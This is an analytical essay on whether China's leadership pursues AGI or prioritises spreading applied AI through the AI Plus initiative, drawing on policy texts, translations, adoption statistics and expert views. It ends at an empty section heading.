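# Is China racing toward AGI or prioritizing the spread of applied AI?

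## What does it mean to say that China is racing toward AGI?

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems. American politicians and executives often describe the two countries as racing, usually toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive tasks about as well as skilled humans. Specialists on China disagree about whether the Chinese government wants AGI. Some think it does, while others think Beijing mainly wants AI used in factories, hospitals and government offices, and that the people in China who do want AGI work at a handful of companies.

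The disagreement bears on an argument about AI policy. In *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), Derek Thompson, an American journalist, sets it out in four steps, as he often hears it:

1. America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control.
2. America can't slow down unless China does.
3. China won't slow down.
4. So America can't slow down.

The third step is a claim about China, and Thompson notes that many people who rely on it first admit they are not experts on the country.

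How much the third step matters depends on what each side stands to gain. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) puts the case for racing into a table of payoffs. If both countries hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country does better by racing whatever the other does (4 rather than 3, or 2 rather than 0), even though both would do better if they both held back than if they both raced. Taken literally, the table makes China's intentions irrelevant, because America should race either way.

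Thompson's four steps describe a different game. If the machine may escape whoever builds it, racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint, so its payoff has to drop from 4 to below 3. America's best choice is then to hold back if China holds back and race if China races. Finding out what China is doing helps America choose only in this second game.

### Terms, and a difficult translation

Superintelligence is AI well beyond AGI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The frontier is the most capable AI models at a given time. Diffusion is the spread of a technology into ordinary use across firms, households and government. A country can push hard on diffusion while doing little work on frontier models. AI Plus is a diffusion policy that China's cabinet set out in August 2025 to put AI to use across the economy and society.

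Writers define AGI differently. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reserve the term for systems at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses it for systems that can automate most of the tasks humans perform, a much lower bar. Two people can therefore agree on what a Chinese laboratory is doing but disagree about whether it is pursuing AGI.

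The usual Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose AI", as opposed to AI built for one job such as recognising faces. In an example from the newsletter ChinaTalk, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policy body, stressed the development of 通用人工智能 in spring 2023, and some readers abroad took this as a commitment to human-level machines. A couple of months later, an opinion piece in *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, explained the term as AI that can handle several kinds of task. The Politburo may have had chatbots in mind, since ChatGPT had come out only a few months before its statement.

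The English abbreviation "AGI" can mean even less. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian mentions an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai, but her main subject is "Way to AGI", a Chinese online guide with more than 2 million unique visitors that teaches people to build and sell simple chatbots. The guide recommends 129 foreign information sources, of which Qian counts three that focus explicitly on AGI. Among its hundreds of documents, she found two that discuss AGI as a concept. She suggests that anyone who wants to know how seriously China takes AGI should first settle what they mean by AGI and whom they mean by China.

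### Who "China" is

At least five kinds of actor matter, and their aims may differ. Most of the examples here come from ChinaTalk's early 2025 survey of the evidence.

- **The Party leadership**: Xi Jinping and the Politburo, who set national priorities.
- **The State Council (the cabinet) and its ministries and agencies.** The council issued both the national AI plan of 2017 and AI Plus. Its agencies can also slow companies down: Baidu had a demonstration version of its chatbot ready in March 2023, then waited months for a licence to release it to the public.
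- **Local governments.** Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong have announced AGI initiatives, though the details run to healthcare, urban management and self-driving cars.
- **State-backed institutes**, such as Pengcheng Lab and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Gao Wen, who heads Pengcheng and once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in February 2025 that the world was passing from "weak" to "strong" AI.
- **Private companies.** The founders of DeepSeek and Moonshot AI name AGI as their goal. Robin Li, who runs Baidu, said that the most powerful AI of the day was still far from it.

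CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that AI companies may have different motives from the states that host them. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, argued in testimony to a US House committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI, although some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, talk about achieving it. So a Chinese company could be racing toward AGI even if the Politburo is not. The four-step argument applies to any Chinese actor that could keep going after America stopped. That might be a private company, provided that the state let it continue and it could get the chips.

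### A test for racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define an actor as racing when its main reason for speeding up frontier work is to reach AGI before anyone else. They add that a race needs a finish line. Countries compete over economic output, but there is no GDP race because there is no point at which somebody has won. For AGI, the supposed finish line is a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that its holder could dominate everyone else. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Thompson that he doubts the decisive advantage, though he thinks the prisoner's dilemma is real.

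Nobody can observe a motive directly, so a usable test has to rest on what a motive of this kind would produce. Three marks seem the most telling:

1. **A stated aim to be first.** The aim has to be AGI or something close to it. Wanting a world-leading AI industry is a different and much more common ambition.
2. **Concentration.** The actor moves money, chips and people to the frontier and accepts that other uses will go short. The absolute sums matter less than the sacrifice.
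3. **Urgency about a rival's date.** The actor behaves differently because it expects the other side to get there in two years and not in ten.

An actor with all three is racing. An actor with only the first has an ambition, which may or may not turn into anything.

The test has to exclude two kinds of behaviour that resemble racing. One is fast following, in which a developer reproduces the leader's results soon afterwards and at lower cost. In 2024, after meeting Chinese officials, investors and researchers, the physicist Steve Hsu described a "quiet confidence" that China could catch up within a few years of any breakthrough and win the market that followed. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* reprints a summary of his account by the blogger Gwern. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics thinks Chinese companies take AGI more seriously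 than most observers believe, but he also told Thompson that they see themselves as fast followers. He said they believe American laboratories are doing the hard work on safety and security, which Chinese companies can then build on.

A follower's best models can lag the leader's by the same amount of time as a losing racer's. If the leader stops, the racer carries on, but the follower soon runs out of results to copy and must decide whether to fund the next ones itself.

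Ordinary competition can also look like a race toward AGI. Chan describes Chinese policymakers and industry as running "several different AI races", over how cheaply models run, how widely people adopt them, and how well they work in cars and robots. Firms can win customers in all of these races without anyone reaching AGI.

### Which evidence deserves the most weight

Statements about AGI are easy to make, and people have reasons to overstate or understate their ambitions. A founder who promises AGI finds it easier to hire talented researchers. An official who wants to avoid tighter American export controls has reason to sound relaxed. Political scientists have long studied this problem between states. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* starts from the observation that bad outcomes, including war, can follow when a state cannot credibly show its intentions. The standard remedy is to look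 for acts that would demand too much of someone who didn't mean them. The table orders the evidence by how much each act demands, starting with the least, and gives examples from ChinaTalk and Chan.

| Kind of evidence | Cost of faking it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Slogans and interviews | Almost nothing | DeepSeek's founder: "Our destination is AGI" |
| Official plans | Some reputation if the targets slip | The 2017 plan to make China the world's main AI innovation centre by 2030 |
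| Budgets | Money, once somebody spends it | Bank of China's 1 trillion yuan over five years, for chips, data, robotics, new materials and more |
| Chip allocation | Scarce chips that could serve customers | Industry-ministry "AGI" projects that planned data centres of 1,024 chips |
| Organisation | Other programmes, and the independence of powerful firms | No central AGI project visible in early 2025; a state-led drive for self-sufficiency in semiconductors |

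The industry ministry's projects show why the order matters. Their name suggests that the ministry was pursuing AGI, but judging by their chips, it was paying for something roughly a hundredth the size of the clusters that American companies were then building. Beijing evidently can concentrate resources when it wants to, as it has in its semiconductor drive, which Chan compares to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb.

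Evidence from costly actions also has weaknesses. American export controls keep the best chips out of Chinese hands, so an actor may have a small cluster because it can't get more chips, whatever its intentions. This is why the second mark of racing concerns what an actor does with the chips it has. A government could also hide a programme. So while visible concentration on AGI would be strong evidence of a race, the lack of it is weaker evidence against one.

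### How the claim took hold in Washington

According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Americans began to fear losing the race in 2017, when the State Council published its plan. Companies soon used that fear to their advantage. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors pull ahead. The defence contractors Palantir and Scale AI cited China when they pressed for more military spending on AI, and both won large Pentagon contracts in the same period. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, found the same rhetoric in debates over antitrust and data privacy.

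None of this was about AGI yet. According to Transformer, the idea of a race to AGI gained ground in the Biden administration after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, along with the belief that AGI was close and that whoever reached it first would dominate permanently. In 2024, two widely read essays, one by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and one by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argued that democracies had to reach AGI before China.

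The most explicit official version came that November in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 commissioners approved. Its first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, with multiyear contracts for AI and cloud companies and a "DX" rating to give the project national priority in procurement. If Congress had agreed, the United States would have come close to meeting all three marks of racing. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised Palantir's chief executive, told Martina and Tong (2024) of Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI".

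Obsolete checked the 793-page report for evidence that China was trying to build AGI and found none. The report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in passages urging America to build it. Obsolete also noticed that the commissioners defined AGI in one sentence both as AI as good as humans and as AI that surpasses the sharpest minds at every task. The first definition describes AGI, but the second is closer to superintelligence.

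By July 2025, "the race" had become official US policy, and its meaning had changed. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has "Winning the Race" on its cover, but in its opening lines, as quoted by Asia Times, the rewards go to the country with the largest AI ecosystem. That is a contest over market share and technical standards, and China could be competing hard in it without any interest in AGI.

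Critics conclude from this history that the story serves the people who tell it. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer. Obsolete recalls the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians and defence officials warned of a Soviet lead in nuclear missiles. The warnings helped to justify a large military build-up, but the Soviets turned out to have only four intercontinental missiles.

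The charge explains why so many people repeated the claim on so little evidence, but it can't show that the claim is false. People who profit from a warning may still be right, and Transformer grants that some of those making the claim are sincere. Campaigners for a slowdown and Chinese officials who dislike export controls, meanwhile, would find it convenient if China weren't racing. The claim may also have become truer since people first made it. Thompson reports that experts who once insisted China was not pursuing AGI had grown less certain by September 2026, and points to leaked remarks by DeepSeek's founder, among other things.

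### What a ban would prohibit

The best-known proposal to stop the race is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the first signatories ranged from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to the political strategist Steve Bannon. More than 71,000 people have now signed. They call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, says it is not a ban "in the usual sense" because the prohibition could end.

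The signatories want to prohibit systems that could significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's announcement, sets a lower bar of "most" cognitive tasks. Under either wording, today's chatbots and coding assistants would stay legal as long as humans still outperform them on enough tasks, and so would the narrower tools for health, energy and education that the institute says it wants more of. A country under the ban would still have everything it needs for a diffusion policy like AI Plus.

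It is unclear whether the Statement prohibits AGI. A system that only matches skilled humans falls short of superintelligence, so the text seems to permit it. But such a system could also do AI research, and if it began to produce more capable successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, its developers could reach superintelligence without starting a new project. The Statement contains no limit on computing power and no capability test that developers could use to decide when to stop. It also names no country. One way to carry it out is a Western ban, in which the United States and its allies accept the prohibition and China does not. The four-step argument is against this kind of ban.

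## What does the AI Plus initiative require, and is it working?

China's cabinet, the State Council, finished the AI Plus directive on 21 August 2025 and published it five days later. *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), as translated by CSET, covers six areas of work, each under a heading that begins with "AI+". The "plus" formula goes back to Internet Plus, a 2015 campaign to bring shops, taxis and public services online.

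| Area | Examples of what the State Council wants |
|---|---|
| Science and technology | Large models for scientific research, with open datasets to train them |
| Industry | AI in design, testing, production and services; farm robots and drones |
| Consumption | AI phones, connected cars, home devices, digital assistants and companions |
| People's livelihoods | AI tutors, AI-assisted diagnosis, retraining for workers |
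| Governance | AI in city management, policing, disaster prevention and public tenders |
| Global cooperation | Open-source technology, help for poorer countries, a central role for the United Nations |

Eight more headings cover what these uses will need: models, data, computing power, application development, open-source software, trained people, policy support and security. The more specific instructions include releasing publicly funded copyrighted material and giving university students course credit for open-source work. One sentence tells officials to assess the risk to jobs and to steer resources toward uses of AI that create jobs. Sheehan, in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, called this the highest-level Chinese document he had seen that directly addresses unemployment from AI.

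The motive is largely economic, according to Trivium China's *The AI Plus initiative*. About 22% of Chinese people are over 60, and forecasters expect 32.5% by 2035. The leadership wants growth to average at least 4.5% a year until then. With fewer workers, China can reach that rate only by getting more output from the people and machines it has, and Beijing hopes AI will provide the extra output.

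### What the 70% and 90% measure

The State Council calls for the penetration rate of new-generation smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, by which time the "intelligent economy" should also be a major source of growth. It aims for China to have fully entered an intelligent economy and society by 2035, but sets no percentage for that goal.

In the Chinese original, the State Council's *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), the second target's 90% applies to 新一代智能终端、智能体等应用, or "new-generation smart terminals, agents and other applications". Reports abroad often overstate this target. *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy* (Singer, 2025) took it to cover 90% of "wide swaths" of economic life, a goal the directive does not contain. CSET's English translation leaves out "and other applications", while the translation by Geopolitechs,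 a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, keeps it.

The State Council's examples of smart terminals include cars, phones, computers, robots and wearables. Agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user. If nine in ten adults carried a phone with an AI assistant, officials could plausibly announce that they had met the 2030 target, even if AI had barely changed how China makes steel.

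It is also unclear what the percentage is a share of. Geopolitechs reads it as a share of people. Sheehan asked several experts, including Chinese specialists in law and policy, whether it covered the six areas or the whole economy. Their answers differed, and most added that the wording was unclear. The United States Studies Centre in Sydney found no guidance on how to measure penetration. Even the state magazine Beijing Review loosened the wording, to "the penetration rate of AI technology", in *China's AI blueprint* (2025).

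Sheehan thinks both targets are close to impossible to reach and "more gestural than actual". "Gestural" seems the safer judgement, because the difficulty depends on what the targets count. They look easy to reach if they count people with AI phones, but hopeless if they count firms in every industry that have put agents to work.

### How the directive becomes action

A directive like this has no budget attached. Sheehan describes what follows as "call and response". The leadership signals that a technology matters, and officials understand that doing almost anything about it can earn them better appraisals and faster promotion. Companies and investors follow, hoping for subsidies. After the national AI plan of 2017, a district police bureau in Beijing spent 2.75 million yuan on software for tracking people, and a development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI venture fund. China's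 share of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017, according to Singer. Nobody can separate the plan's effect from a boom already under way, but Sheehan, who was reporting on it at the time, believes the plan made a real difference.

AI Plus has set off a similar sequence. Manufacturing in Chongqing, a province-level municipality in south-western China, shows how the stages connect.

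**Ministries write sector plans.** The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, drafted and coordinates AI Plus, and quickly followed it with a plan for energy. In January, the industry ministry, MIIT (2026), posted a plan for factories, issued jointly with agencies including the NDRC and the regulator of state-owned firms. One of the plan's goals, in CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, is to select 1,000 "benchmark enterprises".

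**Local governments set their own targets, often higher ones.** Without waiting for the industry ministry, Chongqing published its AI Plus action plan on 13 December. *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (Chongqing Municipal Government, 2025) brought the 70% target forward to 2026 and set a target of 80% for 2027. Local governments had experimented for almost a decade before "AI+" appeared in central policy, according to *‘AI +’ Initiatives Multiply After Years of Experimentation* (Hope, 2025).

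**Chongqing's plan names the offices responsible for every task.** For factories, the city's economy and information commission is listed first. The executive vice mayor convenes the departments, and the city's development and reform commission runs the effort day to day.

**State-owned firms get a reason to spend on AI.** Executives whose bonuses or promotions depend on profit will hesitate to buy experimental software. Chongqing therefore counts a state-owned firm's AI spending as profit when it appraises the firm, as long as the spending falls under research. Nationally, an NDRC official promised to open government offices and state-owned firms to AI deployment, which would give suppliers large early customers.

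**Officials create demand for AI and places to experiment with it.** Chongqing collects and publishes lists of "scenarios", which are specific tasks for AI in real settings, such as inspecting car parts or easing traffic jams. It also plans to buy more algorithm services for the city's shared AI platform. The State Council also wants national pilot bases where companies can share computing power, data and models instead of each building their own. Chongqing is building the one for human-resources services.

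**The city subsidises computing.** It gives companies vouchers toward renting computing power to train or run models. It is also considering "token vouchers", which would pay for AI by the amount of text processed.

By July 2026 the city had turned all this into a five-year plan, the Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026). The plan calls for 50 AI-equipped "future factories", 50 future schools and 30 future hospitals, and for increasing the number of large AI scenarios from 30 to 200.

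The plan's table of 13 indicators also shows how easily the plan could become a box-ticking exercise. The penetration rate should exceed 90% by 2030, but the table gives no figure for 2025, even though the city had promised to pass 70% within months. Eleven of the 13 targets, including the one for penetration, are "expected" rather than binding. The two binding targets limit illegal content in training data and set a pass rate for what models generate. Another target is to increase the number of high-quality datasets from 85 to 5,000, and an official under pressure could get a long way toward that by splitting up large datasets or lowering the standard.

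The NDRC official said in the interview translated by Geopolitechs that the commission wanted to avoid "superficial or herd-like behavior". Chongqing has promised to set up a statistical system for the intelligent economy, in line with national arrangements, so a definition of penetration may still come. Until then, officials will find it easier to count projects than to measure whether anyone benefits from them.

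### Who uses AI in China

The best figures are counts of users. The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), an official body that surveys internet use twice a year, put the number of generative AI users at 602 million in December 2025, or 42.8% of the population, up 25.2 percentage points in a year, according to Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026). Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026) reported that the total had passed 700 million, more than half the population, by the end of June 2026. The newer total is an estimate, according to Wang's *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* (2026).

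The bar for being counted in these numbers is low. CNNIC's December figure includes anyone who had used a generative AI product in the previous six months, according to the newsletter China Innovation Watch. If the two totals are comparable, growth has also slowed, from an average of more than 12 percentage points per half-year in 2025 to about 7 in the first half of 2026. At that pace, the share would reach roughly 70% at the end of 2027, which would just about meet Beijing's target if it chose to define penetration this way.

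TechNode (2026) reports a stricter count from QuestMobile, a company that tracks app use: stand-alone AI apps had 499 million monthly users by May 2026, up 85.4% from a year earlier. ByteDance's Doubao had 382 million, Alibaba's Qwen 167 million and DeepSeek 130 million, and many people evidently use more than one. The average user spent 183 minutes a month in these apps, about six minutes a day. Most of this use probably isn't very demanding work. In CNNIC's survey, 76% of users said they ask AI questions, although the use of AI office tools more than doubled in a year.

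It is hard to say whether China is ahead of the United States or behind. China Innovation Watch compares the 42.8% with a figure of 54.6% from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis for November 2025, and concludes that China trails. But the American survey covers only working-age adults, while CNNIC's figure covers the whole population, including children and the very old. Comparing the same age groups would narrow the gap and might close it.

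Microsoft uses one measure for every country. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) reports that 31.3% of working-age Americans used AI in the first quarter, 23 points below the St. Louis figure. The Wire China quotes Microsoft's rate for China in 2025 as 16.3%, about half the American rate. Microsoft's post gives the same figure as the world average before the latest quarter, so The Wire China may have picked up the wrong number, or the match may be a coincidence. Either way, a Chinese percentage from one of these sources isn't comparable with an American percentage from another.

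Evidence about firms is thinner and less encouraging. PwC's *Empowered by Intelligence, Bound for Innovation* (2026), the China report from a survey of 1,217 companies worldwide, found that heavy use of AI hadn't yet brought many of them measurable returns. The problem isn't unique to China. State-owned firms, which Beijing wants as early adopters, started from a low base. In a 2022 survey cited by Trivium, only 4.5% of their executives said their digitisation efforts were meeting expectations, and 60% said their firms were still at an early stage. Many of these firms rushed to install DeepSeek's models in early 2025. A few months later, the newsletter ChinAI, quoted by Sheehan, described the results as "shallow, narrow, and slow".

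### Is China good at diffusion?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who also writes the ChinAI newsletter, argues in *China's AI Implementation Gap* that China's record shows it is much better at inventing technology than at spreading it through the economy. People who take AI Plus seriously often assume that China is best at spreading technology.

Ding's argument rests on the idea of a general-purpose technology, one that keeps improving and has uses almost everywhere, but brings its full benefits only after the industries that adopt it make changes of their own. Electricity, for example, raised productivity once factories had reorganised around it. Ding writes that the United States outgrew Britain and Germany between 1870 and 1914 because it spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across almost every branch of industry, without dominating the newest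 sectors. If AI follows the same pattern, the country whose ordinary firms learn to use it will gain most, even if another country builds the best model.

Ding's evidence that China struggles with this comes mostly from earlier digital technologies:

- China ranked 83rd in the world on an index of access to information technology and its use, 67 places behind the United States.
- In 2020, fewer than one in ten small and medium-sized Chinese firms had begun using predictions from data to improve how they worked.
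- In 2018, more than 85% of American firms used cloud computing, over double the Chinese rate.

The cloud gap matters because most firms will never own large numbers of AI chips, and the easiest way for them to get computing power and models is to rent them from a cloud provider. Ding blames the gap partly on policy. Censorship and rules about where companies may store data cut small firms off from foreign services, and large state-owned firms worried about letting others hold their data. He also points to a shortage of people who can apply AI. China had less than half as many AI practitioners as the United States, and its universities and companies collaborated less on research.

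Much of this evidence predates ChatGPT, and some of the obstacles have shrunk. Regulators largely blocked the public release of language models for the first eight months of 2023, but Sheehan reports that they began to streamline approvals in 2024 and openly embraced the companies after DeepSeek's success in early 2025. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, also let firms use AI without relying on the cloud. Sinocities' *The "Low trust-Open Source" Paradox of AI Adoption in China* describes firms that run such models on their own closed systems, partly because they don't trust outsiders with their data and partly because it is cheap. They still have to connect the models to that data, which is difficult.

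Ding's critics point to China's successes, including mobile payments, which Ding himself concedes spread very quickly. Electric cars are another obvious example. Singer expects AI Plus to fall short, but warns that China's strengths in 5G and industrial robotics caught American policymakers unprepared. Sheehan disagrees with Ding more broadly, and thinks China has spent about 20 years moving into more advanced industries by spreading technology well.

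These examples don't all count equally against Ding. Shopkeepers could accept mobile payments by sticking a printed code on the counter, and people who buy electric cars get a finished product, so neither group had to reorganise anything. Industrial robots are closer to what AI Plus requires, because a factory has to redesign its production line around them. Ding argues that Chinese firms adopted robots slowly, but the reports he cites for this date from around 2019 and 2020. If Singer is right about what China has built since, robotics is the best evidence against Ding. The 700 million people who use chatbots, like the users of mobile payments, show that Chinese consumers take up new technology quickly, which Ding never denied, but not whether Chinese firms can reorganise their work around it.

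Even someone who agrees with Sheehan about the past may doubt this plan, as Sheehan himself does. Call and response needs local governments with money to spend, and their revenues have suffered since the property boom ended. Fiscal revenue fell from about 25% of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19% in 2025. It also needs investors willing to follow the government's lead. Private investment in Chinese AI companies dropped from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024, after regulators had spent years punishing the technology industry. The task has also become harder. In Singer's example, a hospital needs months or years of development before AI fits its medical procedures, its existing systems and the law.

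Sheehan also offers answers to each of these points. Most AI companies and many factories are in the richest places, such as Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong, which could work out the problems first. The directive gives officials political cover to try things that might fail. It may also encourage judges to let developers train models on copyrighted work, which costs the state nothing. He still thinks the initiative is more likely to fail. If China does spread AI widely over the next five to ten years, he expects the cause to be an economic recovery, cheaper technology or stubborn entrepreneurs rather than the directive. In his experience, these documents have most of their effect in about the first two years, and more than half of that time has passed.

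### What AI Plus reveals about the Party's priorities

Even if AI Plus fails, it can still show what China's leadership wanted. Sheehan noted that the State Council doesn't present AGI as the source of the changes it hopes for and pays fairly little attention to frontier models. Only one of the directive's 14 main headings is about improving the models. He expected AI Plus to be the Party's largest effort to mobilise money, chips, skilled people and officials' time for AI in the coming years. All four are scarce in China, so if the leadership is steering them toward applications, applications are probably its top priority.

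Judged by the three marks of racing, AI Plus does not look like a race. It does not aim to reach AGI first. It spreads effort across six areas and every province, whereas a racer would concentrate it. Its dates follow China's own planning calendar and do not depend on when an American company might build a given system. The current five-year plan ends in 2030, and 2035 is the Party's deadline for "basically realizing socialist modernization".

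Sheehan based the inference, made in September 2025, on an official plan, which is easy to publish. The case has grown somewhat stronger since, because cities like Chongqing have begun to commit resources they can't easily recover, including officials' time and computing subsidies. Still, the evidence can only show how the Party ranks its priorities, and AGI may be one of them.

Analysts such as Julian Gewirtz have asked whether the public focus on applications could be meant to hide an AGI effort, and Sheehan says that nobody can rule it out. AI Plus and an AGI effort might not interfere with each other much. A frontier programme needs many chips and a fairly small number of exceptional researchers. AI Plus draws mostly on local officials, schools, hospitals and factory managers, who would be of little use in training a frontier model. The two would compete mainly for chips and money.

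Some analysts read AI Plus itself as evidence of an AGI drive. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American research institute, argued that AGI is a top-priority project for the Party and that the August directive "codified AGI-linked targets". The text doesn't seem to support the claim about targets, since it sets none for AGI and never mentions it, an omission Trivium called glaring. But the Jamestown Foundation also argued that Beijing is pursuing frontier breakthroughs and diffusion together, and the directive doesn't contradict that. Trivium thinks diffusion comes first, but it points out that several state-backed institutes run projects related to frontier models, and it thinks military research at the frontier is highly likely.

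Chongqing's five-year plan includes both ambitions. Alongside the future factories and hospitals, the city wants its 通用人工智能 research institute to develop systems that can generalise across fields and learn and evolve by themselves, which sounds much closer to AGI than to "general-purpose AI". The same paragraph lists emergency response, medicine, education and transport as areas where the city wants to use the results.

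## What do Beijing's plans and leaders say about AGI?

China's central leadership has written very little about AGI. In the texts that analysts cite most often, the term 通用人工智能 appears in a research topic of the 2017 AI plan, a sentence from a Politburo meeting in 2023 and a clause of the Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030. Local governments have used the term much more freely. It is ambiguous, so the surrounding text is usually a better guide to what a document means.

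### The 2017 plan and the Politburo

The State Council issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017, and the plan's measurable goals are industrial. According to the OECD's *National New Generation AI Plan*, the State Council wanted Chinese AI to match its competitors by 2020 and lead the world in some fields by 2025. By 2030 it wanted an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan, with related industries worth ten times as much.

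The case for an AGI goal rests largely on one research topic, 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论. In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (Jamestown Foundation, 2025), Johnson translates this as "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" and concludes that AGI was on the research horizon from the start. But the Chinese could equally refer to theory for general-purpose AI. It could even mean general theory about AI, because 通用 ("general") can grammatically describe either the AI or the theory.

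Johnson also points to the State Council's call for AI with 强泛化能力, "strong generalization capabilities". A system generalises when it copes with data it hasn't seen before. A program that looks for tumours in scans needs that ability as much as an AGI would, so the phrase is weak evidence of interest in AGI. Later in the paper, Johnson writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use the term 通用人工智能, which seems to contradict his own quotation.

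In October 2018 Xi led a Politburo study session on AI, one of the half-day seminars the leadership holds almost every month on a topic he chooses. He urged scientists to enter the 无人区 ("uncharted zones", or more literally "no-man's-land") of AI research, and described AI as a way to win the initiative in global technological competition. Johnson concedes that Xi didn't mention AGI, but argues that the speech "presupposed AGI ambitions". The speech is good evidence that Xi wanted Chinese scientists to make original discoveries, but a leader who cared only about better factories and weapons could have given the same one.

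The official summary of the Politburo's April 2023 meeting does use the term. The Politburo told officials to "attach importance to" developing 通用人工智能 (要重视通用人工智能发展), build an environment for innovation and guard against risks. 重视 is a mild verb that means taking a subject seriously, and it doesn't commit officials to achieving anything by a given date. Johnson leaves this statement out, though it is better evidence for his case than the 2018 speech.

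Enthusiasm among less powerful politicians seems to have faded soon afterwards. Some delegates championed an AGI "moonshot" at the 2023 annual meetings of China's legislature and its advisory body. A year later, most of them saw AGI as a distant goal with little bearing on the country's economy, according to a ChinaTalk report quoted in *China's AI Strategy* (Rinehart, 2025).

### What local governments mean by it

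Beijing's city government went furthest in supporting AGI research. In 2020 it set up the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) with support from the science and education ministries. According to Johnson, the institute's task is to build "general intelligent agents" with core human cognitive abilities. That is close to AGI by most definitions, so BIGAI is probably the clearest early sign that some officials were willing to support AGI research. Its dean, Song-Chun Zhu, said in an interview that most people use "AGI" as a fundraising term, according to Geopolitechs's *What is AGI*.

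In May 2023, within weeks of the Politburo's statement, Beijing's municipal government issued measures to promote 通用人工智能. One measure is 探索通用人工智能新路径, "exploring new paths toward AGI", through robots and brain-inspired systems. "AGI" is the natural translation here, because people look for new paths to something they don't yet have. But the same document, whose plan ran only to 2025, also called for applying 通用人工智能 to medicine, finance, self-driving cars and city government. Unless officials expected AGI within two years, they must have meant general-purpose AI there.

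In April 2025, Shanghai's industry officials divided AGI into five fields: embodied AI, AI for science, spatial intelligence, group intelligence and brain-inspired intelligence. Johnson sees a comprehensive AGI agenda in the list, but a city that only wanted to support its robot makers and research companies might have produced a similar one. Shenzhen, a centre of China's electronics industry, promised "high-level application" (高水平应用) in its AI action plan for 2023 and 2024 and did not mention AGI in the plan's title.

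Elsewhere the term looks like a label for attracting business. In December 2023 Inner Mongolia held a "general AI" contest for more than 120 companies and opened a centre for bringing general AI into industry. Days later Anhui province co-hosted another contest, with over 300 teams, and offered some winners large subsidies if they set up their projects locally. These efforts resemble Sheehan's call and response.

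### Xi's study session of April 2025

Xi spoke at a second Politburo study session on AI in April 2025. A few months earlier, DeepSeek had released R1, a model that persuaded many people abroad that a Chinese company could compete at the frontier. Both sides in the debate over China's intentions cite the session but quote different parts of it.

Rinehart, writing for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank in Washington, starts with the state broadcaster's headline, which included the instruction to "maintain an application-oriented approach". He then quotes Xi's call to integrate AI deeply with industry, which would upgrade traditional sectors and open up new ones. Johnson puts that passage in a footnote and doesn't mention the headline. He bases his case on Xi's calls for advances in basic theory and for AI hardware and software under Chinese control, neither of which Rinehart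 quotes.

Johnson also relies on a slogan, 占领先机、赢得优势, which he translates as "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". Nothing in the Chinese corresponds to "decisive", which recalls the decisive strategic advantage. 先机 means an opportunity that comes from moving early. Elsewhere in the paper, Johnson translates the same slogan as "gaining the upper hand and securing an advantage".

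The session as a whole suggests that Xi wanted both original research and widespread use, and that his officials chose to put widespread use in the headline. Johnson calls the session a "tacit endorsement" of AGI as an attainable goal, but he doesn't quote Xi using the term on this occasion either.

### Twelve characters in the Five-Year Plan

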